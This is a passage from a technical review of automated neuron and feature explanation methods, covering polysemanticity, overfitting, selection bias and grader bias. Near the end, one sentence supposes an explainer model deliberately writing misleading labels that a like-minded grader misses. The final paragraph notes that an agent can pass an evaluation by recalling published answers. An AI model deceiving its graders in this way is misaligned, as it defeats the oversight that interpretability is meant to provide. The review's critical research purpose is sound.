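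Scoring on all text would reveal the omission, but might still understate it. If A's activations were 10 and B's were 5, the explanation that names only A would score 0.93. Pearson correlation depends on squared distances from the average, so B, which makes up 40% of the activating texts, would account for only about 14% of the variance. This weighting is reasonable if strong activations matter more, but not if the aim is to find everything that activates the neuron.

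### Explanations as logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote explanations as formulas that join concepts with OR, AND and NOT. They studied an image classifier, using pictures with a label for the object, part or colour at each pixel. They counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. Their search started with single labels and added one label at a time, keeping the ten formulas with the best intersection over union (IoU) at each step. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-label formula raised this to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

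The average IoU across neurons rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic. Another 28 neurons had formulas that looked like lists of unrelated things but described a single visual pattern. For example, counting labels would wrongly classify the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as polysemantic, because the dataset had no label for the vertical rails that all three have.

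The higher IoU of longer formulas is weak evidence that they describe neurons better, because a search that can keep the shorter formula never has to accept a lower score. It is also easy for an extra label to help. Let q be the share of the newly covered pixels on which the neuron is active. Adding a label with OR raises the IoU whenever

q > IoU / (1 + IoU)

Starting from an IoU of 0.059, the threshold is 5.6%, so a label can improve the formula even if the neuron is inactive on 94% of the pixels it adds. The neuron would be active on the other 6%, well above the 0.5% expected by chance, so the label would have some connection with the neuron, but few people would say that the neuron detects it.

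Pearson correlation has a similar weakness when concepts are rare. Making a small addition to the list raises the correlation if q, the rate at which the added concept activates the neuron, is more than half the list's current precision. If the precision is 0.6, adding a concept that activates the neuron 31% of the time raises the correlation but makes the list less precise.

The search may also miss the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) analysed how each operator changes the fit. OR adds pixels, including some where the neuron is inactive, AND keeps only the pixels that two concepts share, and AND NOT removes the shared ones. They used this analysis to build an algorithm that guarantees the highest IoU under the usual restrictions on formulas. When labels overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from earlier searches did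 not have the highest IoU, even though those searches used IoU to choose them.

A formula can also score high without being informative. Mu and Andreas studied a second model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons had an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Most sentence pairs probably meet these conditions, so any neuron that is active on more than half of all pairs would fit the formula fairly well. Mu and Andreas marked this neuron "unclear". They interpreted another neuron as sensitive to gender, although its formula scored only 0.123.

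### PRISM: five descriptions per unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) replaces formulas with ordinary sentences and gives each unit five of them. PRISM works in three steps:

1. It runs a large set of web texts through the model and selects 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of the unit's activation range. This includes texts that a search for only the very strongest activations would miss.
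2. It converts each excerpt to an embedding and sorts the embeddings into five clusters.
3. For each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, with the most active tokens in brackets, and describes what they have in common.

In the example above, the first step would sample texts about B, and the second would probably put them in their own cluster. But the method produces five clusters for every unit, even one with a single meaning. Because the embeddings represent whole excerpts, a neuron that responds only to full stops could get one cluster about sport and another about cooking. Gemini would then have to detect that the bracketed tokens were the same in both.

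The paper scores a description by generating texts that fit it and checking whether they activate the unit more than ordinary texts do. The score is an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The single descriptions in the last column come from OpenAI for GPT-2 XL and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method for the other models.

| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
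| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The paper emphasises the best-of-five figures, but comparing the best of five attempts with a single attempt is unfair, as one of its own controls shows. When the experimenters randomly reassigned descriptions among GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single descriptions of the correct neurons, though the average fell to 0.52. PRISM's real descriptions beat the reassigned ones by 0.20 on the best score and 0.13 on the average, so they clearly contain information. But a typical PRISM description is no better than a typical one from OpenAI.

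This test also can't show whether PRISM solves the problem it was designed for. The test measures whether texts that fit a description activate the unit, which is close to precision. In the two-concept example, the description "A" would score nearly 1 by itself, and adding "B" would not raise the best score. A test of coverage would start with texts that activate the unit and count how many fit at least one of the five descriptions. It would also need a comparison with five descriptions of another unit, because five descriptions will fit more texts by chance than one will.

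### NeuronScope: splitting and refining

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of descriptions vary. Their method also clusters explanations instead of texts:

1. GPT-4o reads the neuron's top texts and writes broad explanations that include every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits these into separate conditions, each starting with words like "This neuron activates when".
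3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining explanation in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round. A fine-tuned simulator scores the candidates by correlation, and the best one survives.

Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. On average, they found about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Frequently active neurons may have more concepts than most, so these averages might not apply to a whole layer.

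The rewriting step raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in Llama's layer 5. Some gain is expected when a program picks the best of up to 40 candidates by a noisy score. The only numerical comparison is with the same method without rewriting, so the results don't show that splitting an explanation is better than leaving it whole.

The counts of concepts are also doubtful, because the explanations can overlap. One Llama neuron received three explanations: the token "Rolla", the names of towns known for an institution or event, and the names of any town in the world. Each includes the one before, so joining them with OR is equivalent to "any town" alone. Either the neuron responds to town names in general and has one concept, or the last explanation is too broad. For the same neuron, Choi and colleagues' method produced a single description: eight American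 towns, including Rolla, Corvallis and Auburn, with a university often appearing nearby. This is arguably more useful than the three explanations.

### Measuring how polysemantic a unit is

Several researchers have tried to measure polysemanticity directly. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, worked with image models. They embed the image regions that activate a neuron most, divide them into two clusters and compute

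polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity of the two cluster averages

The index is near 0 if the clusters have the same meaning and higher if they differ. The method always produces two clusters, just as PRISM always produces five, even if the neuron has only one meaning. For example, pictures of dogs might split into those facing left and those facing right. PRISM's index is similar but uses the average similarity of the five descriptions, so it also depends on how Gemini words them.

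An index of this kind needs a chance baseline. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) try to supply one for an image classifier. Their index multiplies three numbers: how well a neuron's top image patches separate into clusters, how closely the clusters match the image categories, and how clearly each cluster fits one phrase. They compare each number with its value on randomised data.

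The baseline for cluster separation seems faulty. Gupta and Kumar describe rotating all of a neuron's embeddings together to destroy their structure, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged and so preserves the clusters. The real and randomised values should be almost identical, yet the paper reports near-perfect separation between them. Either the program differs from the paper's description, or the separation has another cause.

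The index is also too unreliable to be a good guide to which neurons need more than one description. Neuron rankings based on 40 patches had a correlation of only 0.42 with those based on 50. Agreement between two text encoders on the fit between clusters and phrases was only 0.21.

### Polysemanticity in autoencoder features

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* explains how autoencoder features can stay polysemantic. If an autoencoder has fewer features than the layer has concepts, either some concepts have no feature or some features cover several.

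In the paper's ranking test, explanations worked slightly worse for dominant features, the quarter with the largest share of activation. Zhang and Wang interpret this as polysemanticity that existing evaluations hide. The ranking test alone can't establish that, because a feature with a single concept that is hard to describe would also score low. Short explanations might also have left out some of a feature's concepts, but when Zhang and Wang asked for longer explanations on 28 autoencoders, the gap remained on average.

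Better evidence comes from 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data with known concepts and scored without a language model. After a correction for how common each concept was, dominant features were less often active for only one concept than other features were. This test measures polysemanticity directly, but only on artificial data.

In real models, only about 65% of the autoencoders had lower ranking scores for their dominant features, and two designs, Gated and JumpReLU, had slightly higher scores for them on average. Zhang and Wang suspect that their training settings left too many features active in those two designs. In their synthetic experiments, where they controlled the number of active features directly, JumpReLU had the largest gap. The evidence supports the claim that some polysemanticity survives in features, but it doesn't establish how much.

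An autoencoder may split a concept such as colour among several features, each active only when colour appears in a certain context, such as near gendered words. Each feature then resembles an AND of concept and context more than an OR of several concepts, and "colour" would be too broad an explanation for any one of them. Zhang and Wang's two features for articles and possessives, which had almost the same effect on the model, illustrate this problem. A method that only adds alternatives to an explanation would make it even broader.

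### One score for several meanings

A single score for a polysemantic neuron makes sense if it applies to the whole list of descriptions. "A or B" is one explanation, and a correlation of 1 on all text correctly shows that it predicts the neuron's activations. Scoring each description separately and combining the scores is harder to justify. In the two-concept example, "A" scores 0.77 and "B" scores 0.63, so their average is 0.70 and their maximum is 0.77, even though "A or B" scores 1.

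It would be more informative to report each description's precision and how much recall the list would lose without it. In the example, A and B both have a precision of 1, and the list would lose 0.6 of its recall without A and 0.4 without B. If "any town" is correct for the Llama neuron, "Rolla" adds no recall and should not count as another concept. Requiring a minimum precision for each description, perhaps 0.5, would also stop a list from scoring higher by adding concepts that seldom activate the neuron.

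Even a list that meets these conditions may add little understanding. "Cradle, autobus or fire escape" could predict activations well, but a researcher who knew only the list would not know that the neuron responds to vertical rails, and so would not expect it to respond to a picture of a cot or a prison window. Predictions about such new cases test understanding better than the score on the original concepts. Mu and Andreas did something similar when they used their formulas to alter inputs in ways that predictably changed the models' answers.

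## Explanations overfitted to their examples

An explanation overfits if it fits the examples used to write or choose it but fails on other inputs. This can happen in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The explainer's examples may cover only part of what activates a unit, such as the inputs that activate it most strongly. The examples may all come from one corpus. Or a researcher may generate many explanations and keep the one with the highest score, which may be high because of luck or a quirk of the grader.

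### Strong and weak activations

OpenAI showed its explainer only the texts with the highest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares this choice with two alternatives on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and graded them, using activating texts from the whole activation range. These are the median scores:

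| Texts the explainer saw | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top texts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Texts from every part of the activation range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The differences are small compared with those between features, and embedding scores are highest for explanations written from top texts. But the medians don't show that these explanations were better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature and worse at recognising texts that activate it weakly. Accuracy fell at low activations for all three methods, but fastest for explanations from top texts.

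Two features from the paper illustrate the opposite errors.

| Feature | Texts the explainer saw | Gist of the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Top | A buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | Buffers and zones, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top | Food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

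The first feature seems to respond partly to the letters "buff", which an explainer could not guess from texts about buffers. For the food feature, the wider sample apparently obscured the pattern, and the explainer wrote an explanation that fits almost any sentence. Showing the explainer more varied texts therefore helps prevent explanations that are too narrow, but can produce ones too vague to be useful.

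The comparison also favours the wider samples because the grading texts, like those samples, came from the whole activation range. EleutherAI made this point about its own earlier experiments, where it expected scores to rise when the explainer's examples matched the test texts. If the grading had used only top-activating texts, it would probably not have revealed how narrow the "buffer" explanation was.

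Whether an explanation from top texts is overfitted thus depends on whether it should also describe weak activations. EleutherAI found that these tend to have less to do with a feature's apparent concept, especially in small dictionaries, which is a reason to ignore them. But Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations below the range their descriptions covered, and someone tracing the cause of a particular output can't ignore those.

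Adding more examples helps only a little. Using 40 texts instead of 10 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and using 60 did not raise it further.

Another approach explains new features without example texts, so it has none to overfit to. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model's internal representations and fine-tunes the model's later layers to describe the feature in words. The trained model can explain features it has not seen before, including features from other autoencoders. But the encoder, not the decoder, determines when a feature is active, so a description based on the decoder direction still needs testing on text.

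### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case of an interpretation that fits only one corpus. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through BERT, a language model released in 2018. They called each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence a neuron, so their neurons differ somewhat from the hidden-layer neurons in later studies.

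The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed by corpus. Among questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one corpus would have found a clear and apparently well-supported explanation.

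Bolukbasi and colleagues found similar results for other neurons. They had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets from 25 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. Random directions in BERT's representation gave patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

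Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with a common topic. The direction doesn't necessarily represent that topic, and the furthest sentences in another corpus may share a different one. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. The most generous annotator found 1.6 patterns per set, and the strictest found 0.56.

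Some of the structure was real. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce across four corpora, but most of the single-corpus trends did not hold in all of them.

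Later work on sparse autoencoders gives some reasons to expect a weaker illusion for sparse features. Every BERT neuron has ten highest-scoring sentences in every corpus, even if they are unrelated to its role, whereas a sparse feature can be inactive on an entire corpus and so get no explanation from it instead of a misleading one. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the median detection score was also about the same on the Pile (0.76) as on RedPajama, another large text collection (0.74).

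However, similar scores on two corpora don't rule out the illusion, because BERT's neurons also had clear patterns in each corpus. A proper test would be to write an explanation from one corpus and score it on the other. Van der Ben and colleagues found that feature scores change between corpora, but this is also inconclusive because their explainer generated a new explanation for each corpus.

The choice of corpus also affects how much evidence there is for each explanation. In a 10-million-token sample of RedPajama, 15% of the features in a Gemma autoencoder with 131,000 features were never active, and 30% were active fewer than 200 times. On the Pile, the figures were 1% and 15%. In an autoencoder with 16,000 features, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama, which suggests that the larger autoencoder had learned more dataset-specific features. If so, relying on one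 corpus becomes riskier as autoencoders grow.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to test interpretations on several datasets therefore still applies. Mixing corpora also helps. Choi and colleagues, for example, collected texts from both chat conversations and web pages. However, an average score over a mixture can hide that an explanation works on only one part of it.

### The best of ten explanations

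Explainers can easily write many candidate explanations, so a natural approach is best-of-k selection, which scores all k candidates and keeps the best. This finds better explanations, but it also inflates the selected explanation's score.

Suppose that ten explanations of a neuron are equally good, each with a true score of 0.50, and that chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For normally distributed noise, the largest of ten values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winner is then

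0.50 + 1.54 × 0.1 = 0.654

The winner appears to be about 0.15 better than the others, although it is no better. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.56 for two to 1.97 for 25 and 2.25 for 50.

Real candidates differ in quality, so selection usually does some good. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then

winner's expected lead over the average = 1.54 × √(τ² + σ²)

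share of that lead that is real = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The second expression is the reliability formula from classical test theory, applied to different explanations of one unit. The table shows the result for ten candidates and noise of 0.1.

| Spread in true scores (τ) | Winner's apparent lead | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.154 | 0 | 0.154 |
| 0.1 | 0.218 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 0.344 | 0.275 | 0.069 |

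If all the candidate explanations are scored on the same texts, an easy set raises all their scores together and doesn't change which one scores highest. Only luck that favours one explanation over another affects the choice, so the relevant noise is smaller than the variation in scores between random draws of texts.

Choi and colleagues show that selecting among sampled explanations can be worthwhile. For one Llama neuron, four of five sampled explanations used vague phrases such as "specific terms related to technical information" and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86, a gap too large for noise to plausibly explain.

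Choi and colleagues also found that the average score of the best candidate followed a smooth power law as k increased. A curve fitted to scores for k up to 25 predicted the scores for k up to 50. This curve does not show how much the explanations improved, because they scored the winners on the same texts they used to choose them. Even identical explanations would produce a rising curve if their scores were noisy.

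### New texts and a second grader

The simplest remedy is to choose the explanation on one set of texts and report its score on another, so that a lucky fit to the first set does not inflate the reported score.

For 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues chose the best of 25 explanations on validation texts, then scored it on test texts as well. The two scores were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average, and the test score was often lower. If all of that difference was selection bias, and the candidates' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise would have had a standard deviation of about 0.05, and roughly four-fifths of the winner's lead over the average candidate would have been real. Choi and colleagues reasonably conclude that overfitting to the validation texts was not a major problem at k = 25. Most of their published scores still come from the validation texts, because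 rescoring the winning explanation for every neuron would have taken 116 hours of GPU time.

Testing explanations on new texts doesn't reveal a bias in the grader. If a simulator predicts activations unusually well from explanations that list words, for instance, selection will favour such lists, and they will also score well on new texts. Detecting this bias requires a second grader that wasn't used for selection.

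Choi and colleagues' comparison with human explanations gives a rough test of whether selection exploited the simulator. When an ordinary Llama 70B replaced the fine-tuned simulator used to select the automatic explanations, their average lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, and they were ahead for 65 of the 100 neurons instead of 75. One would expect this if selection had exploited the first simulator. But the human explanations' scores fell too, and the lead as a percentage of those scores was about the same, at 11% and 12%. The human annotator had also revised explanations to score better with the first simulator, though with far fewer attempts.

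This is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of simulators, both Llama models. Agreement between two simulators also can't reveal a fault they share. Puri and colleagues found that the explanations with the highest simulation scores did worse on purity, which suggests that selection made explanations worse in a way that simulation did not measure.

### Revising an explanation

Besides selecting among explanations, researchers can revise them using feedback. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 revise its explanations after testing counterexamples. Each round gives the explainer new evidence, but also another chance to fit noise.

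Liu and colleagues, for example, choose among up to 40 candidates. The multiplier for 40 candidates is 2.16, so noise of 0.05 could raise the winner's score by about 0.11 if every candidate were equally good, which is as large as the biggest improvement they report from rewriting. The improvement is convincing only to the extent that it also appears on texts not used to choose the winner.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, instead test each explanation on newly written text. GPT-5 plays all the roles in a loop:

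1. It writes four explanations from the feature's top ten texts.
2. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature.
3. The program runs the text through the subject model and records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries another text, and the loop repeats.
5. It combines the accepted explanations into a final description.

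The loop corrected some overbroad explanations. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", but "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, so the loop narrowed the explanation to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in program code, and the loop confirmed that a sentence about locking a door did not activate it.

Han and colleagues compared the final descriptions with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They measured how well new text written from the explanation activates the feature (generative accuracy) and how well the explanation predicts activations on held-out text (predictive accuracy). Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

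Han and colleagues take the larger gain as evidence that their explanations have greater causal validity. A simpler reading is that the gain comes from how the loop selects explanations. It accepts an explanation when text written from it activates the feature, which is nearly the same test as generative accuracy, even if the final test uses new texts. SAGE's final output also includes examples that reliably activate the feature, and a model that saw them could imitate them. Predictive accuracy is the better guide to how much the explanations improved, and by that measure the gain is modest. With ten features per layer, the figures for individual layers are uncertain.

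Writing texts from an explanation mainly tests whether the explanation is too broad. EleutherAI points out that this test can miss other errors. Its example is a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Given the explanation "the word stop", a model might write only sentences with "don't stop". The feature would be active on all of them, so the test would not show that the explanation was too broad or that "won't" mattered. Even so, when EleutherAI tried this test on 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, a significant fraction failed to produce sentences that activated the feature.

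### Close negatives

Testing an explanation on close negatives exposes excessive breadth more directly. These are texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the unit. For example, suppose that 60% of the "stop" feature's activating texts contain "don't stop" and 40% contain "won't stop". The explanation "stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

Let one in 100 random texts contain "stop", and half of the close negatives. With a perfect grader, the balanced accuracies would be:

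| Explanation | Random negatives | Close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | (1 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.995 | (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 |
| "Stop after don't" | (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.80 | (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.80 |

Changing the negative examples reverses the ranking. A program that selects or revises explanations using random negatives would therefore choose the broad explanation every time, and more candidates or more rounds of revision would not correct this.

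In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) design both scoring and revision to address this problem. They argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. Their method tries to falsify an explanation by using sentences similar to the activating ones as close negatives. It also divides each explanation into structured components and refines it step by step through a tree of possible revisions.

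Ma and colleagues found that both the structured format and the tree-based explainer improved explanations. The close negatives also exposed biases in existing methods, as the "stop" example would suggest. The negatives used to revise an explanation should be different from those in the final test, because the explanation can overfit to them too.

Which texts count as near misses depends on how similarity is measured. For a feature that responds to the word "is", a useful near miss would be similar in grammar rather than topic. Near misses can also come from texts that activate similar features. In EleutherAI's tests, a significant fraction of explanations could not be used to tell such features apart. EleutherAI also suggests replacing an active word with a synonym that does not activate the feature, which would test whether the explanation covers too many words.

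An explanation that gets half of the close negatives wrong could still be right about nearly every sentence on the web, because close negatives are rare. Researchers therefore need random texts to estimate an explanation's everyday accuracy, and close negatives to find where it stops working.

Near misses can also help when writing an explanation. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies this idea to neurons in image models, building on an earlier method, FALCON. The method gives the explainer one set of images that activate the neuron and another set of similar images that do not. The resulting descriptions were more specific, and better at separating the two kinds of image, than those based on activating images alone. The method can also remove the information that the two sets share before matching a label to the neuron, so that what remains is closer to the cause of the activation.

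Close negatives matter most for ambitious labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tried to falsify the claim that certain features represent reasoning. When the reasoning texts that most strongly activated a feature were altered, some no longer activated it strongly, and steering with the features barely changed benchmark results. In the settings studied, the autoencoders could favour simpler patterns that occur alongside reasoning. Suppose a feature responds to a phrase that is common in worked solutions. The label "reasoning" would fit its top texts and correctly predict that it ignores most random web pages. Only a worked solution without the phrase, or the phrase in a text without reasoning, would show that the label was wrong.

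## Bias in the grader

A close negative exposes a faulty explanation only if the grader can tell that the text doesn't fit. A grader that accepts anything loosely related to the explanation will miss the error, however well the researcher chose the texts. Like human examiners, language models that grade explanations differ in skill and bias, and both affect the score.

### Skill and leniency

Averaging over more texts or runs reduces a grader's random errors but not its bias, because a model that is too strict about legal vocabulary will be just as strict on the next run.

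Leniency is the simplest bias. Suppose that grader A accepts 95% of the texts that activate a feature and 20% of those that don't, while grader B accepts 80% and 5%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.875. Their plain accuracy, the share of all texts they get right, depends on the mix of texts:

| Share of texts that activate the feature | Lenient grader A | Strict grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
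| 4 in 14 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The middle row is roughly the mix in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders. GPT-4o-mini reads an explanation and 14 texts, ten random and four from the feature's activating texts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. If the score is plain accuracy, a grader that rejected every text would get about 0.71. *SAEBench* uses the same grader for every autoencoder, so much of the grader's bias cancels out in comparisons within the benchmark, but not in comparisons with scores from another grader. *SAEBench* supports its use of a model as judge with the human ratings in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Those ratings are weaker evidence about GPT-4o-mini, because the main grader in that paper was Llama 3.1 70B.

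Asking the grader for the probability that each text activates the feature would solve part of the problem. The researcher could then compute an AUROC, which depends only on how the grader ranks the texts and not on its threshold for classifying a text as activating.

Real graders differ in leniency. The table shows how often other models matched GPT-4o's ratings in Puri and colleagues' comparison, which covered about 288,000 texts.

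| Grader | GPT-4o's rating: not expressed | Partly expressed | Clearly expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |

Llama 70B recognised more of the clear cases than GPT-4o mini did, but it also found the concept in more of the texts where GPT-4o found none. Those texts were about 12 times as common as the clear cases, so Llama agreed with GPT-4o on about 11,400 fewer of them than GPT-4o mini did, and on only about 2,600 more of the clear cases. GPT-4o is only a reference here, and GPT-4o mini may agree with it partly because the two are related.

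Agreement was worst on texts that GPT-4o rated as partly expressing the concept. Puri and colleagues exclude such texts from their scores, so changing the grader also changes which texts are included.

### Leanings towards certain explanations

A grader that is equally lenient toward all explanations raises all their scores. A preference for certain explanations is more harmful because it can change which ones rank highest.

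A grader may give higher scores to descriptions in familiar wording. Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade their structured descriptions, a format new to it. On GPT-2 features, these averaged 0.66 on purity, compared with 0.78 for the better of the two kinds of ordinary description. On clarity, where the model writes new texts from the description, the two were almost equal (0.68 and 0.70). The structured descriptions may have been worse at separating natural texts, or GPT-4o-mini may have been worse at applying them. A grader trained on the format could help settle this.

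A grader can also ignore the explanation and guess from the text alone, for example by predicting activity on the one striking word in a sentence. Shuffled explanations test for this, and Chen's near-zero scores with them suggest that such guesses added little to simulation scores on those texts. Fuzzing needs a separate check, because a rule that didn't use the explanation outscored the stored graders on that task.

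Puri and colleagues describe a bias that the explainer and grader could share. A model might mention the language when a feature responds to a concept only in German, but omit it when the feature responds only in English. An explainer with this bias would label a feature that responds only to apologies in English "apologies". A grader with the same bias might interpret that label as referring to English, and so would not penalise the omission.

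### The same explanations with different graders

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* measures how scores change with the grader and with the explainer. In one experiment, three models graded the same explanations. In another, Llama 70B graded explanations from four sources. Each cell below gives the median detection score, then the median simulation score. A dash marks a combination that the paper does not report.

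| Explanations by | Graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Graded by Llama 70B | Graded by Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 0.75 / 0.30 | – |
| Llama 70B | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.26 |
| Llama 8B | – | 0.70 / 0.26 | – |
| A person | – | 0.74 / 0.36 | – |

Replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the grader raised the simulation score from 0.29 to 0.33, while detection fell slightly and fuzzing stayed at 0.76. The paper attributes the gain to simulation being a more complex task, which gives a stronger model more room to do better. This gain is about as large as the difference between the best and worst explainer models, so researchers who changed graders could easily mistake the effect for an improvement in their explanations.

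The simulation figures cover only 100 features. All-at-once simulation doesn't work with Claude, so Claude and Llama may have used different procedures. If so, the gap between them reflects more than the choice of model. Llama 8B has identical medians and quartiles as a grader and as an explainer, for both fuzzing and detection. This would be an unlikely coincidence and may be a copying error.

Two graders can have similar median scores and still disagree about individual features. Claude and Llama, for example, could both have a median near 0.73 on detection but rank the features quite differently. The high correlations between GPT-5-mini's and GPT-5's scores in *C2R* are better evidence of agreement on individual features, but those two models are closely related.

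### When one model explains and grades

Boggust and colleagues used one model as both explainer and grader, which they note is common practice. They argue that a model can judge its own work reliably because checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one, and that separate calls to the model keep the earlier conversation from influencing the grading.

Neither point rules out biases shared by the explainer and the grader. A model that misunderstands medical abbreviations when it writes an explanation will also misunderstand them when it grades one, because both calls use the same weights. The ease of checking suggests that the grader can be skilled, but a skilled grader can still be biased toward certain explanations.

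They also repeated their comparison on 520 features with GPT-4o as both explainer and grader. They report that the relative differences between the kinds of description stayed nearly identical, but the lead of the structured descriptions over those written with OpenAI's prompt fell from 0.24 to 0.09 on clarity, and on detection a lead of 0.02 became a deficit of 0.01. Because the experiment changed the explainer and the grader together, it cannot show whether GPT-4o-mini had favoured its own explanations.

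*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines the roles even more closely. GPT-4o reads the texts that most activate a feature, describes the feature in one sentence and scores it from 1 to 5, in the same reply. It scores how clear the pattern is and never tests the description on other texts. Human annotators also scored 100 of the features. Their scores matched GPT-4o's on 91, differed by one point on seven and by two points on two. Even if every disagreement had gone in the same direction, the average would have moved by only 0.11, less than the method's lead of 0.19 over its closest rival. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the scale as people do. But the annotators followed the same instructions, so a pattern that doesn't hold in other texts could have misled both.

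The table above shows no sign that graders strongly favour their own explanations. Llama 70B scored Claude's explanations about the same as its own, and scored the person's higher on simulation. Puri and colleagues' results are similar. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, explanations by GPT-4o mini and Llama 70B tied on responsiveness (0.78) and purity (0.70), and GPT-4o mini's scored 0.04 higher on clarity. The ties don't rule out bias, because Llama's explanations may have been better and GPT-4o mini may have scored its own too generously. Van der Ben and colleagues used only one grader, so their results can't show whether graders favour their own explanations either.

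The errors discussed so far are unintentional, but an explainer could also write deliberately misleading labels, and a grader with the same blind spots as the explainer might not detect them.

### Answers that a model already knows

Some newer systems, called interpretability agents, design and run their own experiments before writing an explanation. One way to grade them is to check whether they reach the same conclusions as published research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) and found that an agent can score well on this test by remembering the published conclusions.

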